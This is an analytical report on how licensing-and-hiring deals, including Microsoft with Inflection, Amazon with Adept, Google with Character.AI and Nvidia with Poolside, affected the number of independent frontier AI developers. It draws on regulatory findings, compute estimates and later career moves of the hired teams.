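# Licensing-and-hiring deals and the number of independent frontier AI developers

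## What the deals are and what is being counted

In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a large technology firm pays to use a startup's technology and hires many of its staff, while the startup continues to exist as a separate company. An early deal, which later ones copied, came in March 2024, when Microsoft (2024) announced that Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the startup Inflection AI, would lead a new division called Microsoft AI. Inflection was two years old, trained its own AI models and ran a chatbot named Pi. Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* reports that nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees followed the founders and that Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which appointed new leaders and kept operating.

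Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have since made similar deals. Lawyers often call them "reverse acquihires", after the acquihire, an older practice of buying a small company for its people. People disagree about whether these deals have left fewer independent companies building the most capable AI, and whether having fewer would make AI development safer or more dangerous. Both questions depend on what the deals transfer and which companies are counted.

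### The parts of a deal

The most detailed public account of the terms is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which removed the sums before publishing it. Fridman, drawing on press reports, puts the licence fee at $620 million. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to others. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the licence so that the people it hired could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

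The remaining $30 million bought a waiver in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft for recruiting the team. Microsoft made the job offers only once it had that agreement. The offers went to individuals, with no minimum number who had to accept, and a few people stayed or went elsewhere. Other deals take a smaller share of the staff. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to license the model-building software of Poolside, a startup that makes AI models for writing code. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia offered jobs to 109 employees and that the three founders stayed.

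Much of the licence money ends up with the startup's investors. Fridman quotes other legal scholars who regard the fee as a disguised payoff to the venture capitalists, and Poolside has told its investors that it plans to pay them all of Nvidia's $6 billion by the end of 2027. The payouts vary widely. Accel, an early investor in the data-labelling company Scale AI, expected $2.5 billion after Meta's deal, while the backers of Adept, an AI lab whose founders went to Amazon, only got their money back. Employees whom the buyer does not want are often left with worthless shares.

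After such a deal, the company still has its name, its products and the ownership of its technology, but not many of the people who made them. Inflection turned from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses, and Microsoft extended it more credit and lent back some of its former engineers for a transition period. Character.AI, a chatbot company that made a deal with Google, signed an agreement in November 2026 to sell itself for $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. By contrast, Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in what remains of Poolside.

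A licensing-and-hiring deal can move a whole team to another company, as a purchase would, through employment contracts and a licence. In a purchase, the buyer takes over the company or its business, and in the United States both sides must notify the competition authorities beforehand if the deal is large enough. In ordinary recruiting, people leave one at a time and the new employer pays the old one nothing.

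People disagree about which of the two it resembles more. Microsoft argued to the CMA that it had merely hired people on the labour market, as any employer may. The regulator answered that a team arriving with established projects and shared ways of working is worth more than the same people hired separately, and that such a team could count as a business in its own right. Hannah Pittock, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, goes further. She argues that a startup at the front of AI can buy computing power and data from suppliers, so the research team is the competitor, and whoever hires the team has absorbed a rival. She also quotes the writer Kevin Kwok, who takes the opposite view that the deals "are in fact hiring". Her premise about computing power is doubtful, as Poolside's troubles before its deal will show, but her argument about teams doesn't depend on it, because a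 lab that loses nearly all its researchers at once loses its capacity to build models, whatever else it can buy.

The parties' motives are also in dispute, though they don't affect the count of developers. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that its $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq appeared to be structured to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Microsoft said it did not buy Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one.

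### Frontier developers and independent developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Who counts depends heavily on what "near" means. The CMA described frontier models as those "advancing the state of the art". California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a numerical threshold. As the National Law Review summarises it, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

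A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it becomes a less accurate measure of which companies are near the frontier over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross the threshold without coming any closer to the best models, while better training methods let a lab reach the frontier with fewer operations. A company that crossed the threshold once and then lost its entire research team would also still qualify, even though the count is meant to measure the effect of such losses. A test based on capability avoids these problems, but someone has to decide how many months behind the leader still counts as near.

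Inflection also shows that a capable model can have little commercial weight. The CMA found that Pi was broadly comparable to many of its competitors in general intelligence and accuracy, but that it drew less than 5 per cent of British web visits to the chatbots the regulator measured, and that rivals did not see it as a serious threat. The CMA was assessing competition for customers, and on these findings it cleared the deal. We can't infer from the clearance whether the loss of Inflection mattered for safety, because a lab with hardly any customers can still train a dangerous model or publish a useful safety method.

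An independent developer is one whose decisions on research, release and safety are not controlled by another developer, or by a firm that supplies its money or its compute (the computing power used to research, train and run models). Hardly any leading lab is independent in every respect. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent most of their compute and have large technology firms among their shareholders. Google DeepMind is part of Google and cannot be independent of it, so it makes sense to count Google as the developer. Google owns data centres and designs chips, and it relies less on outside suppliers than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

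British merger rules recognise three levels of control. Lawyers at the firm Weil describe the lowest, "material influence", as an ability to influence another company's commercial policy. In the Inflection case the CMA treated OpenAI as part of Microsoft on this ground because of Microsoft's 2019 investment, though it said it had reached no final view. Macfarlanes' later commentary, *Open and shut?*, reports that after a 15-month investigation the CMA concluded it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. That conclusion concerns the reach of merger law and does not settle how freely OpenAI makes its decisions. *California SB 53* (2025) instead defines affiliates by direct or indirect control, so a minority shareholder that also supplied a lab's compute would probably not be one.

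The choice of test changes the count even for a single deal. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection were three legal entities before the March 2024 deal between Microsoft and Inflection, and they were still three afterwards. The number of separately controlled model-building teams among them fell from three to two, or from two to one if Microsoft and OpenAI are treated as one, as the CMA assumed. None of these counts is wrong, but the count of legal entities is useless for judging the deals, because a licensing-and-hiring deal by definition leaves the company in existence.

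A lab can also be independent in some decisions and not in others. A cloud supplier may be able to limit the size of the models a lab trains but have no say over whether the lab publishes an alarming test result. For safety, the relevant power is the ability to delay a release or stop a training run, and a shareholder register is only indirect evidence of who has it.

### Why the number might matter

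People who worry about advanced AI often worry about race dynamics, the pressure on developers to move faster or take less care because rivals may get there first. When there are fewer developers, one that pauses to run more tests has fewer rivals to lose ground to. Fewer developers might also find it easier to coordinate on safety through agreements or shared practices, such as joint testing or limits on what they build. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is 59 per cent with five developers and 35 per cent with ten.

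The same arithmetic also supports having more developers. If each developer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing some dangerous flaw in a common technique, the chance that at least one notices it is 97 per cent with ten developers and 83 per cent with five. Both calculations assume that the developers are independent, which is a strong assumption about companies that copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. A warning from one lab is also of little use if the others ignore it. Still, Pittock has roughly this benefit of more developers in mind when she identifies the harm as the loss of an "independent center of decision-making". She points out that the researchers may well leave the buyer later, but that this does not bring back the company or the experiments it would have run.

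Having fewer developers also concentrates power. Customers and governments have fewer alternatives when they dislike how one developer behaves, and a small group of executives decides more of what gets built. In *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, Siegel Singh (2026) argues that unexamined deals reduce the variety of AI technology, and that this makes it less safe. Her evidence is stronger for the commercial effects. After Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google and OpenAI stopped buying data from Scale because they feared Meta would learn their secrets. She gives no example of reduced variety making AI less safe.

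An agreement to slow down for safety is also an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, so the two sides are hard to separate. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The US administration called this "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning that it suspects the leaders want protection from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a competition lawyer, thinks that existing law already leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Whoever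 is right about the law, a small group that can easily agree on safety limits can also easily agree on terms that benefit only its members.

### From a deal to a change in behaviour

For licensing-and-hiring deals to affect safety by way of the number of developers, four things have to follow from one another:

deal → loss of a developer → change in the number → change in behaviour

Any step in this chain can fail. Groq designs chips and Scale AI labels data, so even large deals with them did not reduce the number of frontier developers. Poolside kept its founders and the right to use its own software, and may go on training models. If a lab does drop out, the total may still not fall, because new labs may open, some founded by people who left the old ones, and a buyer with no leading model of its own may become a frontier developer with the team it has hired. The last step can fail because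 two evenly matched companies might race harder than one leader and nine companies far behind it. Control over AI can also shift without any change in the number of developers, if one survives but comes to depend on the buyer's money.

Counting developers before and after the deals cannot test the first half of the chain, because it doesn't show what the deals caused. The effect of the deals is the difference between the number of developers now and the number there would be now without the deals. Economists call that second number the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Suppose the count rose from eight to ten but would have reached twelve without the deals. The deals then reduced the number of developers by two, even though the count grew. Or suppose it fell from eight to six because two labs were about to run out of money, and a buyer hired their staff in the last month. The deals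 then had no effect on the count, because both labs would have closed anyway.

Poolside comes close to the second case. In a letter to shareholders, which Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn't Buy* relays from the Wall Street Journal, the company said it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips. It failed to raise the money in time and lost the cluster. Poolside was explaining a deal to its own investors, but the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* independently reported that the company had lost its contract with the chip-cloud company CoreWeave, giving a missed deadline for bringing the first chips online as the reason. Poolside still had its research team at the time, so Pittock's view that any good team can simply buy compute seems too optimistic. Without Nvidia,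 Poolside might have found another backer, sold itself outright or faded away. In the last case, Nvidia's $1 billion investment may have kept a developer in business.

Regulators also don't know what would have happened without a deal, so they rely on a convention. In the Inflection case, nobody suggested a different baseline to the CMA, so it compared the deal with the conditions just before it, as if Inflection would otherwise have carried on. Yet the CMA also found that Inflection would have struggled greatly to win customers from its rivals. The convention is reasonable for a merger inquiry with a deadline, but it is not evidence that Inflection would still be training frontier models today.

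The deals may also encourage or discourage the founding of new labs. An investor who sees Poolside's backers collect $6 billion may be more willing to fund the next AI lab, but a researcher who sees colleagues left behind with worthless shares may decide to stay at Google. Fridman and Siegel Singh both expect this discouragement to be strong. A list of existing companies doesn't include the startups that people decided not to found.

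## Case records: what became of the absorbed labs

Three labs that trained their own large models made licensing-and-hiring deals within five months in 2024: Inflection with Microsoft on 19 March, Adept with Amazon on 28 June and Character.AI with Google on 2 August. If such deals have reduced the number of frontier developers, the labs lost should be among these three. A deal only removed a frontier developer if the lab was near the frontier, stopped training large models afterwards, and would have continued without the deal. There is decent evidence on the first two conditions for Inflection, and less for Adept and Character.AI. The evidence on the third is poor for all three labs, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

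### How close to the frontier they were

Of the absorbed labs, Inflection has the strongest claim to having been a frontier developer. It finished training Inflection-2 in November 2023. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) reports that training used about 10^25 operations on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The company called the model the second most capable language model in the world, after OpenAI's GPT-4. On MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, it outscored every model in the company's comparison except GPT-4.

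The next version came out on 7 March 2024, twelve days before the deal. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) claims more than 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance using 40 per cent of the training compute. These were the company's own tests, and the programmer Simon Willison remarked that he hadn't known GPT-4's training compute was public. Still, in *8th March 2024*, Willison (2024) thought that if the claims held up, Inflection-2.5 was in GPT-4's class along with new models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral. A month earlier, GPT-4 had had no contenders. One of Inflection's competitors told the CMA that the published scores put Inflection close to the leading chatbots, but that the company had released only a limited set of them and newer models had since done as well or better. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, so Inflection was probably about a year behind OpenAI and roughly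 level with several other labs.

By California's training-compute threshold, however, Inflection was not a frontier developer. The law begins to apply at 10^26 operations, and training Inflection-2, supposedly the second-best model in the world, took a tenth of that.

It was on the way to becoming one, though. Inflection said in November 2023 that it would train larger models on the full capacity of its cluster of 22,000 chips. The company was still assembling this cluster that year: Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) had put it at just over 3,500 H100s in June. If all 22,000 chips had run as efficiently as the 5,000 did, then

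time for 10^26 operations ÷ time for Inflection-2 = (10^26 ÷ 10^25) ÷ (22,000 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 2.3

A training run a little over twice as long as Inflection-2's would have crossed the California threshold. Inflection's longer-term ambition was to scale up a hundredfold, and it invited recruits to join while it did so. Training a model with a hundred times Inflection-2's compute would have taken about 23 times as long as Inflection-2's run on the same cluster. In practice, Inflection would have needed a far bigger cluster and the money to pay for it.

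Some people who worried about AI risk had noticed these plans. *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, a 2023 forum post, argued that Inflection belonged with the leading labs because of its funding, its models and its apparent intention to train systems 10 or 100 times the size of GPT-4 within 18 months. The post left open whether the "we" in the company's statement meant Inflection or humanity. It also complained that Inflection's safety page didn't mention catastrophic risks and that the company seemed to have no sizable safety team. Inflection said it took safety seriously and had been the first to sign the White House's voluntary commitments. Whoever was right, an independent developer lost to such a deal was not necessarily careful about safety.

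Character.AI is harder to classify as a frontier developer. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on conversational models at Google, left to found it in 2021 after Google decided against releasing their chatbot. Kazimirov (2025), in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, a set of case studies for the American Antitrust Institute, describes Character.AI as a competitor to OpenAI that trained its own models and let users talk to them through personalised characters. It raised $193 million, less than a fifth of Inflection's funding. In early 2024 it drew between 5 and 10 per cent of British web visits to the chatbots that the CMA measured, more than either Pi or Microsoft's Copilot. But popularity with people who enjoy talking to invented characters is weak evidence of general ability, and the case for calling Character.AI a frontier developer rests mostly on its founders' aims.

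Adept's claim to be a contender is weaker still. Its founders wanted to build an assistant that could carry out tasks for office workers, using models that Adept would train itself. It raised more than $400 million at a valuation of about $1 billion but never released a public product. Kazimirov counts it as a contender because it presented itself as a company working towards artificial general intelligence. Many startups describe themselves that way, and the description is weaker evidence than a model that outsiders can test. Two of Adept's four founders had also left within its first year, well before Amazon made its offer.

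### What the buyers paid and who left

The $650 million figure for the Inflection deal comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) and Reuters's *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (Hu and Varghese) each relied on a person familiar with the deal. The figure excludes what Microsoft promised the people it hired. A source with direct knowledge told Fast Company Middle East that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion with pay included.

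Hu and Varghese also reported that investors would get back 1.5 times their investment, while Kazimirov gives a range of 1.1 to 1.5 times. The fee alone could not have paid all the investors at these rates, because Inflection had raised more than $1 billion and the fee was well below that. Hu and Varghese name the venture firms Greylock and Dragoneer and "some other investors" as the recipients, which suggests that the rest did not get the same terms. Investors kept their shares in what remained of Inflection.

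Microsoft also acquired computing clusters in the deal. The CMA considered this relevant to assessing the deal, though it would have found a merger without it, and redacted the details before publication. If the clusters included Inflection's own, the lab lost its researchers and its chips at the same time.

Google hired a smaller part of Character.AI's staff, taking the two founders and 30 of about 130 employees, but paid far more per person. Investors received about $88 a share, roughly 2.5 times the price in the 2023 funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. Kazimirov cites a Financial Times headline that put the whole deal at $2.7 billion. Employees who stayed at Character.AI could cash in their shares once.

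Amazon hired Adept's remaining founders and about two-thirds of its employees. Press reports put the licence fee at either about $330 million or about $25 million. The higher figure fits better with the outcome for investors, who had put in over $400 million and roughly recovered their money. Kazimirov writes that most of the fee was to go to them, but a $25 million fee could have repaid them only if Adept had spent hardly any of their money.

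The share of employees who left a lab is a poor measure of how much capacity it lost. Character.AI kept three-quarters of its employees but stopped training models, because the people who left came from its research team.

### What the labs did afterwards

Character.AI is the clearest case. When it announced the deal, it said it would stop developing its own models and build its products on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The licence fee was supposed to help sustain the new business. Two years later, the company agreed to sell itself for $10 million.

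Adept said it would keep building software agents, which carry out tasks for users. Kazimirov wrote in April 2025 that the models Adept had built to power these agents were already obsolete, and that Adept would have to adopt an open-weight model or rent one from Amazon's cloud. This outsider's judgement is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than Character.AI's own announcement.

Whether Inflection AI counts as having stopped depends on the definition. On the day of the deal, its *The new Inflection* (2024) presented the change as a long-planned opening of its technology to developers and businesses. Five months later, the company, which had planned to train on 22,000 chips, limited how many messages free users could send to Pi in order to reduce the strain on its hardware. By October it was selling businesses fine-tuned models that they could own and run on their own machines. Fine-tuning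 adapts an existing model with further training and usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train the original.

Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as chief executive, had said in interviews that Inflection was no longer focused on building the next generation of frontier models. Tech Brew asked him about this in March 2025 for *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*. He said Inflection would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips and called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence a distraction, but he also said the company was still producing new models, with more parameters than its earlier ones and competitive scores.

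White had customers to reassure, so he may have exaggerated in saying "state-of-the-art". There is no sign that Inflection has returned to the frontier since then. In July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) described Pi as running on "custom fine-tuned models", without saying whose models it had fine-tuned. Inflection AI's *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence*, a research page on its website, mentions distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and says that the larger models are Inflection's own. Inflection may therefore never have entirely stopped training models, but it no longer counts as a frontier developer because it stopped trying to train the best ones.

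White also said that training very large models successfully depends on know-how that hardly appears in published papers. He said Inflection and Google could do it, Microsoft "can now, because they licensed our code", and Apple, Netflix and Amazon could not. If so, the deal turned Microsoft into a frontier developer and the number of frontier developers stayed the same. He overstated this, since Microsoft had already trained large models of its own and Amazon was building a family of models called Nova with the help of Adept's former team. But his account agrees with the CMA's on what Microsoft got out of the deal.

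### Two readings of the same deals

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise by its activities, so it doesn't matter that Inflection still exists as a company. But in a 2015 case about the company SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court distinguished taking over a business from buying "bare assets" that anyone could have assembled on the open market. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring staff and buying assets separately, and whether the extra value came from the people and technology having already worked together.

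Microsoft replied that it had not continued any of Inflection's activities, since Pi, its users and ownership of the technology had stayed with Inflection. The CMA answered that technology in this field becomes outdated so quickly that the rights to it have little value without the team developing it. It concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's capacity to develop models and chatbots. The CMA had read internal documents from both companies, and its finding is the best available evidence that a licensing-and-hiring deal can transfer a lab's ability to build models while the company continues to exist.

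The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's sales were too small for the turnover test, so the CMA used one that applies when the merging businesses together supply at least 25 per cent of some product in Britain. It measured web visits to chatbots in February 2024 and found a combined share of 60 to 70 per cent. Nearly all of this was ChatGPT, while Copilot and Pi had less than 5 per cent each, so the deal passed the test only because the CMA treated OpenAI as part of Microsoft. A buyer with no stake in ChatGPT could have hired the same team without reaching the threshold on that measure.

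The CMA decided that it could review the deal, then cleared it at the first stage, where a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition would have been enough to trigger a longer investigation. Pi ranked tenth of fourteen chatbots by web visits, far behind the ninth, and its traffic had barely grown in early 2024 while that of many rivals rose. Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection. Competitors' answers suggested that Inflection was a "peripheral competitor" with no particular strengths, and several attached little importance to the emotional intelligence that Inflection had made central to its product. A potential business customer had seen rivals developing faster. Two competitors, however, named the engineering team and its leaders as Inflection's main asset, and one of them also cited the company's independence from the large technology companies.

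None of this evidence directly shows whether Inflection would have continued training large models. Microsoft came closest to addressing that question when it argued that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to fund the development of its models. The CMA removed most of the passages about Inflection's difficulties from the published decision. Some of the testimony about those difficulties came from parties who wanted the deal cleared and so had a reason to describe Inflection as weak. The web traffic and the competitors' indifference are better evidence because neither depended on Microsoft's case.

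Kazimirov sees the same events as the removal of challengers. He calls the deals quasi-mergers and asks whether they are "synergistic" (the two sides achieve more together) or "cooptive" (an established firm neutralises a company that might have displaced it). He finds that in each case the startup ended up "downstream", building applications on models instead of training them, while its researchers went to work on the buyer's models. He argues that the best indicator of a buyer's intent is what it does with the people and technology after the deal.

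This rule does not distinguish between the two explanations, because a lab ends up building applications whether a giant deliberately eliminated it as a rival or it was about to run out of money. Several of the other clues Kazimirov considers also fit badly with a plan to eliminate rivals. All three licences were non-exclusive, and the $650 million for Inflection was about a sixth of its last valuation, although a buyer who feared a rival would be expected to pay a premium. The price for Character.AI fits his argument better. Kazimirov concedes that Inflection's founders may have realised they were falling behind, and that joining a larger company may have been "a necessary evil" for Adept.

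His objection to looking at the deals one at a time is stronger. He groups them with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and sees one strategy for keeping control of a new technology. A merger inquiry covers a single deal, so a regulator could reasonably clear three in a row because each target was small, without ever considering their combined effect. The CMA's findings about customers also leave open whether Inflection could have trained one more frontier model.

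The labs' funding gives a rough idea of how long they could have kept developing frontier models without the deals. In 2025 Poolside needed $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips, or about $50,000 a chip. At that price, all the money Character.AI had raised would have bought fewer than 4,000 chips, and all the money Adept had raised would have bought about 8,000. The comparison is crude, since chips differ and either lab might have raised more, but without large new investments both would probably have stopped developing frontier models within a year or two. Inflection had raised more than a billion dollars and was already assembling its cluster. It could probably have trained at least one more generation of models before running short of money, so its deal plausibly removed a frontier developer earlier than a lack of funding would have.

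### The later deals

Most of the later deals have had no direct effect on the number of frontier developers, because the companies involved did not train general-purpose models at that level:

- **Scale AI** prepared training data for the labs.
- **Groq** designs chips. Its continuing business was worth $3.5 billion to investors in August 2026, eight months after Nvidia paid $20 billion for its technology and staff.
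- **Windsurf** made a code editor that relied largely on other companies' models.
- **Covariant** trained models for controlling warehouse robots.
- **Contextual AI** built tools that let a company's chatbot answer from the company's own documents.
- **Mechanize** makes simulated workplaces and tests for training AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported talks with Google over a non-exclusive licence and the hiring of some staff. A completed deal would improve Google's training methods and leave the number of developers as it was.

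Poolside is the exception, because it trained large models of its own and had tried to get enough computing power to compete with the leading developers. Its deal with Nvidia also left more of the company in place than Inflection's deal did. The founders stayed, and Nvidia's $1 billion investment valued the company at $12 billion before the investment, as Dina reports. That valuation is weak evidence of Poolside's prospects, since the buyer set it and it may include some of the $6 billion that Poolside is about to pay its investors. The $1 billion is half of what the company had tried to raise for the cluster it lost.

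Whether Poolside still counts as a developer depends on what it trains next. In early December 2026 the deal was less than four months old, too soon to judge a company that has to rebuild part of its team and find new chips. Inflection also said, a year after its deal, that it was still making new models. A new large model that Poolside has trained from scratch, with evidence of the compute used, would be a better sign than any announcement.

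| Lab | Near the frontier before the deal? | Payment and departures | Own large models afterwards | Likely to stop anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Yes by capability, about a year behind the leader; 10^25 FLOP | About $650 million; nearly all of 70 staff | Some, but it left the frontier race | Eventually, though probably not in early 2024 |
| Adept | Doubtful; no public product | Fee disputed; about two-thirds of staff | Probably not | Probably |
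| Character.AI | Unclear; popular chatbot on its own models | About $2.7 billion; founders and 30 of 130 staff | No | Probably |
| Poolside | Aimed for it, but lost its main cluster | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested; 109 job offers | Too early to tell | Unclear; it was short of compute |

### What a handful of cases can prove

Inflection shows that a licensing-and-hiring deal can cause a lab with a near-frontier model to stop competing at the frontier, but one case can't show how often this happens or what the deals do on average. The labs in this sample all accepted an offer, and a lab in trouble is more likely to accept one. Three exits in five months could mean that large firms were copying each other's method of removing rivals, or equally that training had come to cost more than any of the three labs could raise.

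To tell these apart, one would have to compare the absorbed labs with similar labs that made no deal. The CMA came across a very small sample in the internal documents of one company, whose name it removed. These tended to mention Inflection together with Adept, Anthropic, Character.AI, Midjourney and Stability AI. Three of those six made deals in 2024. Midjourney and Stability AI are known for generating images and were never quite competing with the other four. Anthropic reached the frontier and stayed there, but it had large investments from Amazon and Google, so its success doesn't show that a lab could have kept up without a technology giant behind it. Inflection's realistic alternative to the deal may have been a similar dependence on Microsoft, which was already an investor and a lender.

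The deals in the table directly removed at most four independent frontier developers. The number is four only if all four labs were frontier developers, all have stopped frontier development for good, and none would have stopped without the deals. On the evidence above, one or two is more likely.

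## Career and product records: where the absorbed teams went and who started new labs

Buyers or new labs may have replaced the one or two frontier developers lost to licensing-and-hiring deals. Since 2024, Microsoft and Amazon have built models with the teams they hired, and researchers have left large firms to found dozens of labs. However, few of the resulting models have come close to the frontier.

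### What the hired teams built

When Microsoft hired Inflection's team in March 2024, its agreement with OpenAI kept it from building frontier models. Microsoft could not pursue artificial general intelligence on its own or train a model above a certain amount of compute, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Inflection's researchers had left a lab that planned to train much larger models and joined a far richer company that had agreed not to train them.

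Microsoft AI released its first large model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. The company used about 15,000 H100s to train it, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. Dataconomy reported that the model debuted in thirteenth place on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. So for at least the first year and a half after the deal, Inflection was no longer a frontier developer and Microsoft had not replaced it.

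By November 2025 the restrictions were gone. Microsoft set up a "superintelligence" team under Suleyman, with Inflection's Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. In March 2026 Suleyman stopped running the consumer Copilot business to focus on models, as he and Nadella told employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2. It is a base model, the product of the long first phase of training, before the further training that makes a model useful as an assistant. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that this phase took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each of these chips can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If Microsoft got 40 per cent of that in practice, a typical rate, then

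16,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 per second × 3.3 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

That is about five times the compute used to train Inflection-2 and half of California's threshold. Training at 8-bit precision could have doubled the figure, putting the run at the threshold.

Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 0.819 on OpenAI's test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suleyman's public claim, a month after the one to staff, was more modest: he called this score "in the same ballpark" as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. GPT-4 had scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest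 models were already below 0.8.

Microsoft's finished products also come close to the best models without matching them. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that its programming model, MAI Code 2, achieves 98 per cent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price. Microsoft chose this comparison itself, but it still concedes that OpenAI's model is better. Microsoft was a frontier developer by late 2026 if the capability test allows a lag of several months.

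It is less clear that the Inflection deal made Microsoft a frontier developer. Microsoft already had the money, the chips and a reason to rely less on OpenAI, but a contract held it back. By November 2025 its team also included people recruited from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. By August 2026 Ali Farhadi, who had previously run the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, led the superintelligence team (interviewed in Foley 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). Inflection's code, which Sean White credited, may explain a head start, but hardly the whole programme. If Microsoft would have become a frontier developer in late 2025 anyway, its entry does not make up for the loss of Inflection, because without the deal there might have been two developers, at least until Inflection ran short of money.

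Microsoft is also an unusual competitor for OpenAI. Its stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion, it sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, and 凤凰网 reports that Suleyman's comparison drew on technical information Microsoft holds about those models. Microsoft can now decide how large a model to train, which it could not do in 2024. But unlike Inflection, it would lose a great deal of money if OpenAI fell behind.

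Amazon got less from Adept. David Luan, Adept's chief executive, joined Amazon in the summer of 2024 with four colleagues. AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Top Execs from AGI Startup Adept* (2024) lists all four as co-founders. Luan then ran Amazon's AGI Lab in San Francisco, which built Nova Act, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Amazon first showed Nova Act in March 2025. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* reports that Luan was pleased to see it at the top of agent rankings such as REALBench.

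Nova Act is close to what Adept set out to make, but a good browser agent does not make Amazon a frontier developer, and its general-purpose models are still not among the leading ones. Amazon was struggling to keep up in AI when Luan resigned in February 2026, according to *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving* (Bonifield, 2026). GeekWire reported that he said he was leaving "to cook up something new". It was already doubtful that Adept was a frontier developer, and its team did not turn Amazon into one, so the deal probably did not change the number of independent frontier developers.

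Google was already a frontier developer when it made its deal with Character.AI, so hiring Noam Shazeer could strengthen Google but not increase the number of frontier developers. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. At Google he became one of three technical leaders of Gemini, its main family of models, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. In June 2026, less than two years after the deal, he announced that he was moving to OpenAI, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* describes his new job as leading research on model architecture. Dean and Vinyals resigned in August to found a startup.

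Google is still a leading developer without any of the three. A company of its size can carry on after losing its best-known researchers, but Character.AI could not. Although the deal was expensive, Shazeer left for Google's main rival before long. His move did not make Character.AI a developer again, so if Character.AI was near the frontier in 2024, the deal reduced the number of frontier labs by one.

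### The new labs

People leaving large firms have founded far more labs than the deals have removed. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, counts more than 40 neolabs, which are startups that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs and are usually founded by research scientists. These startups raised $40 billion in about three years, most of it in the last year. Google DeepMind, which absorbed Character.AI's founders, is also the largest source of neolab founders, with more than 40, more than the other three frontier labs combined.

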